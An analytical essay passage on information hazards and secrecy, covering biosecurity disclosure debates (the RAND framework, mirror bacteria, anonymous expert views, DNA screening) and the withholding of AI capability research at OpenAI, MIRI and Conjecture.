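In 2019 Crawford, Adamson and Ladish published the post *Bioinfohazards* on the EA Forum. They recommended Bostrom's paper and the article by Lewis and colleagues, then listed the harms of sharing biological information alongside the harms of keeping it secret, which Bostrom's table omits.

Their list of harms from sharing information separates general ideas from practical details, much as Bostrom did, and malicious people from careless ones. Careless people get little attention in most writing about terrorism. In 1997, for example, a rabbit virus began spreading in New Zealand after the government had refused to approve it for pest control, and the authorities believed farmers had smuggled it in. The farmers meant no harm to people, and they had learned from Australia that the method worked. The post also covers information that becomes dangerous as technology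 improves, and good ideas that people dismiss because they first heard a bad version.

Secrecy can also do harm. It can slow progress on defences, allow dangerous work to continue because no outsider hears of it, and leave workers seeing too small a part of a project to recognise its purpose. It can also keep talented people out of a field, or draw attention to whatever someone is trying to hide. In 1972, for example, a graduate student mentioned that her laboratory might use a virus to carry bacterial DNA into animal cells. Another biologist raised safety concerns that her laboratory had not fully thought through, which he could not have done if she had kept the plan confidential.

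Most of the other examples are invented, including an imaginary disease called Sickmaniasis, so the post is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of how often each harm occurs. One of its real examples is wrong. It says the American and Dutch governments banned publication of the H5N1 papers, but the American board gave advice and the Dutch government required a licence.

Crawford and colleagues wrote their post partly because people in effective altruism kept ending conversations about biology by calling something an infohazard. Lewis disagreed in the comments, saying that people were usually discreet for political reasons, since clumsy newcomers could alienate the officials and scientists whose support any proposal needs. A co-author accepted that this mattered more than she had thought, but replied that many people in the community seemed to understand the infohazard "meme" better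 than they understood biosecurity.

### From advice to procedures

Later writers tried to turn the advice into something an institution could use. In *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, Smith and Sandbrink (2022) addressed the problem that had made the plan for H5N1 fail: how to show details to some scientists and not others. They pointed out that medical researchers in Britain already have to apply and be screened for access to patients' records, and suggested that biologists could store sensitive data and methods in similar repositories. They also cited OpenAI's gradual release of its GPT-3 language model as a precedent, so by then biologists were borrowing ideas about disclosure from AI companies. They conceded that researchers had found one existing system for genetic data needlessly difficult, and that judging applicants by their institution's record could shut out scientists in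 poorer countries.

Another reason they gave for early review was that many biologists now post papers online before any journal has reviewed them. In one analysis, only 68% of the sites that host these papers did any screening first. By the time an editor decides to cut a passage, it may have been public for months.

The most detailed procedure comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. Atanda, Nicotra, Sperisen and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Researchers submit their proposal with a short form that usually takes under half an hour to fill in. If the project goes ahead, they complete a longer form within eight weeks or by the project's midpoint, whichever comes first, and they repeat both forms at the end. The forms cover benefits as well as dangers.

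The researchers then score the likelihood of harm from 1, "almost no chance", to 5, "almost certainly", using ranges adapted from American intelligence agencies. They score the impact from 1, negligible, to 5, catastrophic. They average the answers on each scale, and a grid of five rows and five columns assigns the project to one of four groups:

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restriction |
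| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Proceed, but share the results only with people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

In the preprint's example, a project scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for impact. This puts it in the intermediate group, so the team would publish the work without its methods. Withholding the methods would be a substantial loss to other scientists, and the harm it guards against has only the second-lowest impact score. Managers may still weigh the benefits and decide otherwise.

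The grid works worst for unlikely catastrophes, which are the events that most worry biosecurity researchers. Atanda and colleagues admit that it can put a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same box. For an event that would kill ten million people, those chances amount to 1,000 and 100,000 expected deaths. In such cases they advise careful judgement and perhaps a direct calculation of expected harm, which brings back the guesswork the scores were meant to limit. The procedure does provide a written record of the reasons for a decision and a fixed time to review them. Outside experts can advise, but the organisation's leaders make the final choice.

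### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists instead publicised a danger that hardly anyone outside their field had considered. Many of the molecules in living things can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, and life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them. They released a long technical report alongside the article and argued that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed it to be safe.

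Esvelt was one of the 38, and the decision fits his view that experts should debate an experiment before anyone does it. It also fits the advice to disclose information in the way that most helps good actors. The group thought that building a mirror bacterium would take at least another decade, so the warning gave no one a weapon they could use soon. The people most likely to build one were well-meaning scientists. Katarzyna Adamala, the lead author, had worked towards mirror cells herself. A private message could have reached the few laboratories already involved, but it would have missed the students and funders who might take up the work later.

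The warning about mirror organisms carried an attention hazard, because it could prompt a patient, well-funded government to try making them. But scientists had already discussed them in public for years, and silence would not have stopped the research. The case is a poor guide to findings that somebody could exploit soon.

### What official guidance calls it

Governments have mostly kept the older vocabulary. The WHO's 2022 framework for the life sciences has "governing dual-use research" in its subtitle. The 2024 American policy covers "dual use research of concern" and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to replace that policy, in an order that used the term "dangerous gain-of-function research", another phrase from the H5N1 dispute.

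Regulators probably have a practical reason for not adopting the term "information hazard". They have to attach duties to something they can identify, such as a grant, a laboratory or a listed organism, whereas an information hazard can arise from a literature review or a conversation. The official definition of dual-use research already mentions knowledge and information, so officials may also see little need for a second term.

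Researchers who use the newer term sometimes give it the older meaning. Atanda and colleagues quote Bostrom's definition, then define an "information hazard of concern" in words they call synonymous with the American definition of dual-use research of concern. They also cite Lewis and colleagues to support weighing cases along an "openness-secrecy axis", although Lewis and colleagues rejected that picture. Smith and Sandbrink use the looser sense, defining information hazards as "knowledge and insights that can cause harm".

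The term has also spread within a fairly small circle. Sandbrink worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and the RAND project drew on gifts from Open Philanthropy, although RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings. Most laboratories are far removed from these discussions. Smith and Sandbrink cite an index which found that only 1% of countries had appropriate oversight of dual-use research on especially dangerous pathogens.

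## Whether biosecurity circles became too secretive

Secrecy about biology is excessive if it does more harm than it prevents. Nobody can measure that directly, so critics look for signs. People may be withholding something an attacker could easily find, so their silence mostly hinders well-meaning people. They may be withholding something from people who could reduce the danger, as Arnon did when the CDC waited more than two years for his botulinum strain. Or they may be asking for money or trust based on claims that nobody outside their group can check.

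None of these signs is conclusive. Discussing a weakness that is already public can still create an attention hazard, and a claim that outsiders can't check may be true. But someone who defends secrecy in such cases should give reasons beyond calling the information an infohazard.

Even if biosecurity circles became too secretive, the idea of an infohazard may not have been the cause. Governments classified biological research for decades before Bostrom wrote his paper, and people keep quiet for many ordinary reasons.

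The complaints are mostly about effective altruists in biosecurity and the officials and academics who deal with them. Jeff Kaufman (2023), in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*, pointed out that biologists elsewhere have much more open norms. Those norms developed when the main threats were natural pathogens, which can't make use of published research.

### Eleven anonymous answers

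The fullest collection of insiders' opinions is *Anonymous answers*, a series by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice mainly to people interested in effective altruism. Its staff interviewed more than a dozen biosecurity experts and published 11 replies about infohazards in 2024, probably in September, almost a year after the interviews.

80,000 Hours chose people it considered trustworthy and established. They work in national governments, foundations, universities and companies, and all are at least mid-career. Only some belong to the effective altruism community. Because 80,000 Hours picked them rather than running a survey, counting the answers on each side is a poor way to judge opinion across the field. The answers are more useful for the particular problems they describe.

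Four of the 11 experts wanted more sharing. When Expert 3 entered the field, even defining the problem was surprisingly hard because colleagues would not spell it out. Expert 3 blamed a mistaken belief that a few people from very similar backgrounds could solve it by themselves. Expert 3 had also met young researchers outside effective altruism who worried that someone might misuse their work and were delighted to hear that anyone was working on the problem. This suggests that the field's discretion had hidden it from people who wanted to help.

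After researchers recreated horsepox, Expert 9 had to decide whether to publicise the risk, and did so because governments could act on it only if they knew about it. Expert 9 also argued that an adversary able to exploit new biotechnology can read the scientific literature anyway, while one without the skill will struggle to use a new idea. This argument leaves out the people in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, who are skilled enough to use a published idea but not to come up with it themselves.

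Atanda and colleagues describe how al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri began an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical publications. By their account, the group used methods from leading journals and built a crude laboratory, but never managed a large attack. Open publications apparently helped the group get started but were not enough for it to produce a weapon.

Expert 5 thought that exaggeration was more dangerous than accuracy. Someone who hears that a person could build a weapon in a garage in two months and kill a billion people may find the idea exciting. Someone given an honest account would learn that the work would take years, cost a great deal and probably end in arrest. It is plausible that this would deter a lone attacker, but a patient government might use the same account to identify the problems it needed to solve.

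Expert 5 also complained that the government withholds information from the staff who handle orders for synthetic DNA. These staff have to judge whether a customer could use a sequence in a weapon. They can ask the government for help, but it gives them only some of the sequences it believes are dangerous. A company might therefore receive an order for a sequence that worries officials and not know it is a problem. Expert 5 said the government treats the people responsible for stopping such orders as "untrusted third parties", and called this probably the best argument against information hazards.

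If the account is accurate, this is the most harmful kind of secrecy, because it keeps a warning from the people best able to act on it. But the account comes from one anonymous person, who didn't say how many sequences were missing. The officials also face a real difficulty, because a complete list held by every DNA company would be well worth stealing.

Commenters on Kaufman's *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* discussed this problem. One said that some people wanted a public database of hazardous sequences, while another thought that giving access only to DNA companies would be much safer. Kaufman pointed to SecureDNA, an encrypted screening system of the kind Esvelt had proposed. Small DNA-making machines in ordinary laboratories make the problem harder, because a list stored on every machine would be easier to steal. Each machine might instead send its orders for checking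 in encrypted form. A government could still take the machine apart, but a lone laboratory worker would find that much harder to do unnoticed.

Expert 7 made the most serious accusation, that a small number of people had used concerns about infohazards to gain a great deal of power in the field. Expert 7 liked most of them but had seen them make too many mistakes in work that others could check. The expert suspected that their secret accounts of the threats also contained severe mistakes, and said that nobody outside could find them. Expert 7 usually found the secrets people shared unimpressive, but kept them anyway to remain trustworthy. The expert thought that excessive care was currently doing more damage than carelessness.

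We can't check this accusation either, since it comes without names or examples of the mistakes. But it is sensible to judge people's secret work by their public work, and others with access could do the same. Expert 7 also said that people who aren't told the details of the threat can't work out what to do first, and that this is worse for junior staff, some of whom find it demoralising.

Expert 11, the most restrictive, feared that public warnings would inspire attackers, and recalled that even the possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely guarded secret in the early 1940s. Expert 11 preferred to disclose information publicly only when there was no other way to reach the people who needed it. The expert also thought biosecurity should recruit more experts but never become a mass movement.

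The others mostly stressed audience and purpose. Expert 6 would give national security officials the details, give other biosecurity specialists a more general account, and perhaps not mention deliberate misuse to the public. Expert 10 asked whether the listener had the power to act and could be discreet, and warned that talking clumsily about outlandish dangers can damage a speaker's credibility. Expert 1 wanted people to discuss threats without giving recipes, and would no longer publicise the sequences of new viruses that might cause a pandemic, because DNA has become so much easier to make.

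Expert 2, who works in government, thought that academics had too few safe ways to pass on a dangerous discovery. A government contractor who works out a simple way to kill a million people can check a guide to see whether the idea is secret, but a university researcher with the same idea has no such guide and may not know whom to tell. Better procedures for handling secrets might therefore help information reach more of the right people.

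Expert 8 was irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write another explaining how to misuse it, but also thought that much of the field's silence had little to do with dangerous information. People avoid accusing a country of having a biological weapons programme mainly because they hope to work with it later. That silence may be good diplomacy, but it doesn't protect against an infohazard, and claiming that it does would make it harder to question.

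None of the 11 experts called for publishing instructions. They disagreed over how openly to discuss the threats and who should hear about them. Expert 4 suggested that much of the disagreement depends on how likely malicious people are to attempt an attack, but admitted having no good numbers for that.

### A short list of approved ideas

The 2023 EA Forum post that used the cost of respirators as an example gives a newcomer's view. Its criticism of Open Philanthropy is more notable because the writer held a biosecurity scholarship from that funder, which the writer disclosed as a possible conflict of interest.

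According to the post, senior people disagreed about what counted as an infohazard, so junior people could not easily learn what they were allowed to say. A senior colleague who explained why a remark was dangerous might spread the danger. Newcomers therefore deferred to decisions whose reasons they didn't know. The writer added that Open Philanthropy controlled essentially all effective altruist community building in biosecurity, and that its staff were especially cautious and had very little time, so few newcomers could learn the reasoning by talking to them.

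One researcher who commented on a draft said that some junior people treated a handful of approved projects as a "gospel". Others kept asking this researcher whether to expect work on protective equipment or on ultraviolet light that kills germs, as though those were the only choices. A mentor of the writer complained that advocates could not fully explain their policy proposals to outsiders, and said this was causing suspicion and a backlash against effective altruism. A professor sympathetic to the movement did not understand how anyone expected to solve a problem without discussing what it was.

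Some replies supported the complaint. A researcher working on ultraviolet light said they had chosen the subject partly because it involved few infohazards, although work on a technology with more potential for misuse might have been more valuable. They added that a junior researcher who can't publish has little to show an employer. This is only one person's account, but it is a real case of worry about infohazards changing what somebody studied.

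The evidence for a backlash was weaker. A later reader found no clear examples online and asked for some. A biosecurity professional supplied links but described what they showed as suspicion or criticism rather than a backlash. The reader examined one and thought the dispute was mostly about whether to worry about very unlikely catastrophes, which people could have argued about just as fiercely with access to all the facts.

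Another commenter thought advocates could avoid much of the problem by giving the least hazardous reason that is enough to justify a policy. The risk of natural pandemics justifies stockpiling basic protective equipment, and the risk of laboratory accidents may justify developing better equipment. Only a few policies require discussing engineered weapons. This practical advice makes the problem in the respirator example easier to solve than it first appears. But an official who later learns that the advocates were mainly worried about something else may feel misled, which was the mentor's complaint.

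In a footnote, the writer called the potential harm from biological infohazards "very real" and asked for more nuance in how people applied their caution, rather than less caution. The post proposed a clearer manual, a hotline for newcomers unsure whether they could discuss something, and a vetted online forum. The grantmaker at Effective Giving replied that lack of time, donor relations and publicity also kept the field opaque, but thought these obstacles would be easier to deal with. The grantmaker suggested more open discussion of subjects that carry little danger, such as how to maintain the norm against biological weapons.

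Bakerlee and Alexanian had already written guidance on infohazards for newcomers. Some critics thought it urged caution so heavily that it encouraged deference, while others thought it could draw attention to the existence of dangerous ideas. One writer worried that even a post about managing infohazards might be an infohazard. If people can worry that much about a discussion of procedures, the category has become too broad to be a useful guide.

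### What David Thorstad could not find out

The philosopher David Thorstad, writing as a critic, met the same problem while preparing a series of articles on whether effective altruists exaggerate biological risks. He asked high-ranking members of the movement what exactly the threat was, and they told him that the details were too hazardous to share. They also refused his suggestion that they take their concerns to a leading government health agency, or even the CIA, for independent evaluation. One member said they understood why he could not believe them without an argument, and that they accepted this.

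The refusals didn't give Thorstad more reason to accept the high estimates, or a good reason to think the risk was small. Someone who knew of a realistic way to end civilisation would refuse to describe it to a blogger, but so would someone who had a poor argument and sincerely feared spreading it.

The refusal to let a government agency look is harder to defend, because such agencies routinely keep secrets. There may have been innocent reasons for it. Agencies can leak, as the Ames case showed, and the people Thorstad approached may have already briefed officials or thought that satisfying one critic wasn't worth the trouble. We have only his side of the story. Still, a group that seeks large sums to prevent a secret danger should have an independent body confirm that the danger is plausible, even if Thorstad isn't the right person to choose that body.

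Thorstad (2023) couldn't examine the private case, so he turned to the public one. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, he examined the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that engineered pandemics have a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. He found that Ord mostly relied on familiar facts, such as laboratory accidents and the Soviet weapons programme, which employed 9,000 scientists at its height. Thorstad replied that the Soviet programme apparently never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. He also cited a thousand-page report on risky virus experiments, commissioned by the American government, whose worst modelled outcome was 80 million deaths.

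Thorstad's objection to the published argument is serious, but commenters found gaps in his own. One is that the technology available to an amateur in 2085 may be far more dangerous than anything in the historical record. One reader also complained that Thorstad had relied on a few papers and one panel to claim that most experts were deeply sceptical. More openness might narrow this disagreement without ending it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes a similar dispute about AI-assisted attacks, where experts disagree partly because nothing on the feared scale has happened.

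Secrecy also hurts those who think the risk is high. An organiser of an effective altruism group reported having no detailed argument to offer members with backgrounds in biology and engineering, who often dismissed biosecurity as unimportant. Someone suggested in reply that for most purposes it hardly matters whether a pandemic would be existential or merely catastrophic, so there was little to gain from spelling out the worst cases. That is right for most public policy, but the difference may matter a good deal to someone choosing between careers in biosecurity and AI safety.

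The same difficulty arises in small exchanges. When one LessWrong user doubted that any infection could kill everyone, another replied that the first user was wrong, but added that they "probably can't get into why". Withholding the reason may have been responsible, but it left readers unable to evaluate the claim.

### Why biologists don't copy computer security

People who come to biosecurity from computing often find its secrecy strange. Computer security researchers try to break new systems, publish tools that find weaknesses automatically, and explain in detail how they did it. They may give a company time to repair a flaw, perhaps 90 days, before going public. Kaufman, a programmer who had worked in biosecurity for about a year and was employed by Esvelt, thought this culture had been tremendously good for computing but would be disastrous in biology.

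He asked readers to imagine a world where computer security had never developed. Cars drive themselves and robots perform surgery, all using old software that nobody understands. The few people who have noticed the flaws keep quiet. Anyone who made a serious effort could cause immense destruction, but the people with the skill choose to do other things. If researchers suddenly began publishing every flaw they found, many people would die before anyone could repair the systems.

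Kaufman thought biosecurity's level of caution was "about right", mainly because a biological weakness is far harder to repair than a software flaw. He added that programmers can avoid repeating a mistake and that computer users usually have cheap ways to protect themselves, while protecting people from a biological threat could be enormously expensive. He still found the need for caution sad, because the field could move faster if everyone could discuss what worried them most.

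One critic doubted that Kaufman's imaginary world could last. Somebody would exploit the flaws for profit or amusement, the critic argued, and keeping quiet would only let people build more on top of them. Kaufman agreed that the world was unrealistic and said he meant it only to show that a good norm in one setting can be a bad one in another. He added that people can improve detection and defences without publishing attacks, so the choice is not between full disclosure and doing nothing. Another reader noted that criminals can make a lot of money by breaking into computers, while few people stand to profit from a pandemic. Secrecy may therefore last longer in biology, which supports Kaufman's case.

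In a further reply, a commenter questioned who would do the checking. Independent hackers can embarrass a software company because they don't work for it. Many biosecurity specialists depend on universities that carry out the risky research, so the commenter thought they were more like a company's own security department. If so, biology lacks independent critics as well as quick repairs, and secrecy makes the lack of critics worse.

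Kaufman's argument is convincing when applied to publishing a new way to make a virus more dangerous, but it doesn't justify all of the field's secrecy. Companies that screen DNA orders can act on a warning quickly because they can update their software much as other software companies do. The argument also doesn't justify hiding a general strategy, a funding decision or the fact that an independent reviewer has examined a secret claim.

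### How much of the silence the idea caused

Much of the secrecy in biosecurity probably has causes other than the idea of infohazards. Even if nobody had heard of infohazards, diplomats would avoid offending foreign governments, officials would classify lists of dangerous sequences, and grantmakers would be short of time and careful with donors. Even Lewis, who cited Bostrom and favoured caution, said that people were often discreet for political reasons.

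The idea seems to have mattered more in conversation and in newcomers' choices. Crawford and colleagues complained in 2019 that people used the word "infohazard" to end discussions, and the researcher who worked on ultraviolet light described avoiding other subjects because of "infohazard vibes". Someone worried about terrorism might have avoided those subjects anyway, but a vague, technical-sounding term makes it easier to avoid a subject without working out what the danger is.

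An online argument about trust in health authorities shows how broadly people could use the term. One participant claimed that biosecurity professionals and effective altruists agreed that people didn't take infohazards seriously enough. Another strongly disagreed, wished people would talk about infohazards less, especially when they meant risks to reputation, and believed that many effective altruists felt the same. The first participant then conceded that the word was probably overused for reputational risks and that they had just used it that way. Bostrom's list does include embarrassment, so this wasn't strictly a misuse, but it made a public relations problem sound somewhat like the threat of a plague.

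Senior people disagreed in the 80,000 Hours answers about whether the field was too cautious, which doesn't fit the claimed consensus. The effective altruist part of biosecurity seems to have been too secretive about its general reasoning and too slow to arrange outside checks. There is much less evidence that it was wrong to withhold particular technical details, and critics who have not seen those details would struggle to provide it.

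### Attempts to open up

The warning about mirror bacteria in December 2024 was the clearest departure from this habit. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) called for broad discussion. In the technical report, the group acknowledged that publicity isn't always the best way to deal with a threat, but thought it necessary in this case. The EA Forum thread *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks* reproduces this explanation.

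A reader in the same discussion thought that secrecy about other biological threats was probably justified, but said it left outsiders unable to judge how serious they were. Mirror life finally gave people a concrete example, and they argued about it. The EA Forum post *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology* could address the specific organism in the report, a mirror bacterium that feeds on organic matter, and set aside mirror viruses, which probably couldn't use our cells to reproduce. Thorstad had wanted to examine other threats this way, but nobody would describe them to him.

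Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that someone in Open Philanthropy's biosecurity group suggested looking into mirror life, and that in 2019 the organization began funding Esvelt's work on biosecurity, including that question. The funder that newcomers blamed for excessive caution therefore helped start the research behind the field's best-known disclosure. Its role also shows how much one funder can influence which dangers people investigate.

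By 2025 some people saw openness as a lesson from past mistakes. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes discussions in which participants criticised the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering for involving the public so little. They also cited the later dispute over altered viruses as proof of "the perils of secrecy and delayed engagement". They preferred the example of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where clear and enforceable local rules helped persuade the biotechnology company Biogen to build a pilot plant.

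Others have borrowed from computer security where the comparison works best. The SBRC, a consortium founded in 2024, maintains a shared definition of the DNA sequences that screeners should worry about. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, 2026) describes how the consortium also coordinates the response when somebody finds a weakness in screening software. Warning one company isn't enough, because different companies' tools rely on the same biological knowledge and public data and so often share weaknesses. The consortium's work deals with part of Expert 5's complaint, though a shared definition doesn't oblige a government to hand over sequences it has classified.

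Official review of risky research has been slow to improve. Atanda and colleagues note that, according to the NSABB, earlier American policies covered only a small fraction of the relevant work and offered little transparency. They also describe a proposal by Ben Snyder and others for an independent authority that would give scientists technical advice and let them report incidents without fear of punishment. The existing American process applies only to federally funded research, so a privately funded group can still refuse the kind of outside evaluation that Thorstad suggested.

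## Withholding AI capability research and models

Biosecurity researchers mostly fear that someone malicious will use a finding, but many AI safety researchers are just as worried about well-meaning engineers. These safety researchers expect companies to build AI that exceeds human abilities, and they doubt that anyone yet knows how to make it reliably do what people want. If they are right, a paper that helps everyone build more capable AI can do harm even if no reader misuses it, because it leaves less time to solve the safety problem.

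Suppose safety researchers need another 15 years and companies will build a dangerous system in 16. If a discovery saves the companies two years, they will build the system a year before the safety researchers are ready. But if publishing the same discovery also saves the safety researchers three years, they will finish two years before the companies. The case for withholding a finding therefore depends on which kind of research it speeds up more, and nobody has reliable figures for either. It also depends on the premise that advanced AI is dangerous, and someone who rejects that premise will think withholding only slows progress.

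### Whether the GPT-3 paper was a hazard

A demonstration can speed up rivals even if it explains little, which is what Bostrom meant by an idea hazard. In May 2020 OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and could attempt unfamiliar tasks after seeing a few examples. OpenAI did not release the model, but let selected users access it through an online service. Some people in AI safety have still called the paper an infohazard, because it showed every well-funded laboratory that a much larger language model would be much more useful.

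By the end of 2021, OpenAI's competitors Huawei, Naver, AI21 Labs and DeepMind had all announced language models with more parameters than GPT-3. They might have built them without the GPT-3 paper, since Microsoft had announced a model with 17 billion parameters three months before it, and OpenAI had already published research on how performance improves with size. The paper probably made the larger models arrive sooner, but it is hard to say how much sooner.

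Publication also helped people who wanted to study the risks. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, formed in July 2020 to reproduce GPT-3 and released its own models for anyone to download. Researchers outside large companies could then examine how such models work and where they fail. If OpenAI had published nothing, it would still have had GPT-3, but fewer outsiders could have studied anything like it. The downloads also helped people who only wanted better products, so this argument weakens the charge against the paper but doesn't settle it.

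### MIRI's decision to keep its research private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, had worried about its own publications for years. In November 2018 it announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep most results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, explained in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) that MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions, such as what it means to aim a powerful system at a goal, and that nobody could predict what else the answers might be used for.

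Soares compared MIRI's possible discoveries to two ideas from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower bound for each result, so a user knows how large the error could be, but it doesn't make ordinary calculations faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, he thought it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat on its own, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Discoveries like that might lead other people to more powerful AI five or ten years later, so he favoured delays that could be very long.

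He thought this mattered less if advanced AI was already close, because a new theory would have no time to influence how people built it. MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if they had little time left.

Several of his other reasons for publishing less had little to do with danger. Writing up half-formed ideas took time, and few outsiders used them. MIRI's researchers had also caught themselves avoiding ideas they had not yet checked for possible effects on AI capabilities. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private.

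Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit, get feedback, work with outsiders and raise money. He called these drawbacks substantial but said MIRI could now accept them because it was less short of funds than before. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the experiment useful partly because it would show others what happens when a research group withholds its work, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

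Bostrom clearly influenced MIRI. In the announcement, Soares mentioned Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and he wanted MIRI to consider which technologies it would be better to develop first, a theme of Bostrom's. But Soares didn't use the word "infohazard" or cite Bostrom's paper on information hazards, so the announcement isn't evidence that this idea led to the policy.

### Secrecy between colleagues

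MIRI had been keeping secrets for some time before the announcement. Jessica Taylor (2021) described her time as a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017 in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a closely connected group that runs workshops.) She wrote that MIRI became very secretive as its leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner, and that she learned almost nothing about many colleagues' projects. Managers told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, since anyone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Researchers were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who could connect people doing similar work.

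Taylor also wanted to write a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive. People discouraged her, saying that a real conversation about the subject would make it arrive sooner. This stretches the idea of a capability hazard, because a forecast contains no method for building anything. A confident forecast might attract investment, but it might also persuade people to take safety seriously.

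She had a psychotic break in October 2017, which she said involved psychedelic drugs, and came to believe that she had destroyed parts of the world. She asked whether this was surprising after more than a year in a place that encouraged her to think a blog post could do that. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that she had left out the influence of a social circle hostile to MIRI, and he blamed that circle for most of the breakdowns she described. He admitted that he lacked hard evidence for some of his claims.

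Many readers seem to have found Alexander persuasive. In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor noted that her original post's score had fallen from above 200 to 61, while his comment had reached 382. His explanation addresses why people became ill, not whether the secrecy rules made sense. In the follow-up's title, Taylor uses "infohazard" in the narrower sense of something that may harm the person who encounters it at work.

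Readers disagreed about the rules. One thought it made no sense to keep secrets from colleagues who supposedly understood the dangers of AI better than most and needed to discuss their work. Another replied that armies, intelligence agencies and ordinary companies limit information to people who need it, because even trustworthy staff make mistakes. Taylor answered that outsiders would learn almost nothing about how to build AI from knowing who was working on something secret, which was all that the rule against asking concealed. MIRI could have let people say they had a secret project without saying what it was.

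Her answer is convincing about that particular rule. The rule also fits poorly with the reason Soares gave a year or so after she left, which was that researchers should be able to share ideas inside MIRI first and worry about outsiders later. MIRI may have changed its practice by then, or the freedom may have applied only within each project. Either way, keeping secrets from colleagues does a different kind of harm from keeping them from the public, because it directly interferes with finding mistakes.

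### Judging work that nobody can read

Donors to AI safety face a problem like the one Thorstad met in biosecurity. One writer who assessed AI safety groups for donors agreed that researchers shouldn't publish results that might help build dangerous AI. But a funder who can't read the work can't tell whether the researchers are making progress or slacking off, and funding anyone who claims to have important secrets would attract charlatans.

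A MIRI-funded researcher thought donors could judge an organisation by its published work and treat its unpublished work as overhead. This works reasonably well for a group that publishes a lot but is less fair to one whose best work is secret. Still, such a group can hardly expect strangers to trust its claims about work they can't see.

*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* describes a different solution, in which the best researchers gather in one organisation and share their work only with each other. They could then correct each other without spreading anything dangerous. The post also criticises MIRI for not living up to its potential in this role. Even a successful organisation of this kind would need donors to trust it, and its members may come to share the same mistakes because they all work in one place.

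In December 2020 MIRI told donors that the research it had started in 2017 had largely failed and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. Because MIRI had kept most of the work private, outsiders couldn't tell whether the ideas were bad, whether more criticism would have improved them, or whether the problem was too hard.

MIRI then moved towards the outreach that Soares had set aside in 2018. A reader who welcomed the plans in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* argued that people would have to slow down AI capabilities because nobody was likely to solve the technical problem fast enough. To persuade governments of that, MIRI had to explain the danger in public.

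### Conjecture's three levels

The AI safety company Conjecture wrote the most detailed public rules. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy, had earlier co-founded EleutherAI. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* covers only information that could bring forward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It explicitly excludes risks to the company's reputation, which people in biosecurity had sometimes also called infohazards.

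The obvious examples of hazardous capability research are code, techniques or theories that speed up model training. Conjecture also wanted to hide that it was using, or merely interested in, a published technique for faster training. In Bostrom's terms, this is an attention hazard, because outsiders might infer that the technique was worth trying.

The company explained its caution with some arithmetic. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that everyone does is 21%. Even if each is 99% reliable, it is only 74%. Conjecture therefore assigned every project to one of three levels:

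| Level | Who may know | What it takes to make the project more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | Everyone on the project and the company's infohazard coordinator must agree to make it private |
| Private | Members of listed groups, such as the company or another safety organisation | Everyone on the project must agree, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve |
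| Public | Anyone, though staff should use discretion | Nothing |

Leahy was the coordinator and knew every secret. Any employee could ask to start a project as a secret, and Leahy needed a good reason to refuse. Anyone who leaked a secret on purpose, including senior managers, would lose their job.

These rules make it much easier to create a secret than to release one. A reader pointed out that a secret becomes harder to make private as more people learn it, because each of them can object. This is the form of the unilateralist's curse in which any one person can veto an action. Another reader expected the outside advisers to take months over decisions that should take days, and worried that a chief executive who alone knew everything would have nobody to discuss strategy with.

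Conjecture addressed some of the problems Taylor had described a year earlier. Its staff could tell colleagues that they were working on something secret, as long as they gave no details. The company recognised that secrecy could leave people isolated, especially immigrants whose friends were mostly their colleagues. It considered giving everyone some work that wasn't secret, or having someone trusted support the people on a secret project while knowing only its outline. It promised neither, and said it would rather not employ people who found secrets hard to keep.

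Conjecture also gave its staff somewhat conflicting advice about honesty. They were told to admit that the company hid things, and explain why, if someone asked directly. But most of the time they were told to avoid implying that any infohazards existed and to talk about other work. This may have protected secrets, but it made it harder for outsiders to know how much Conjecture was withholding.

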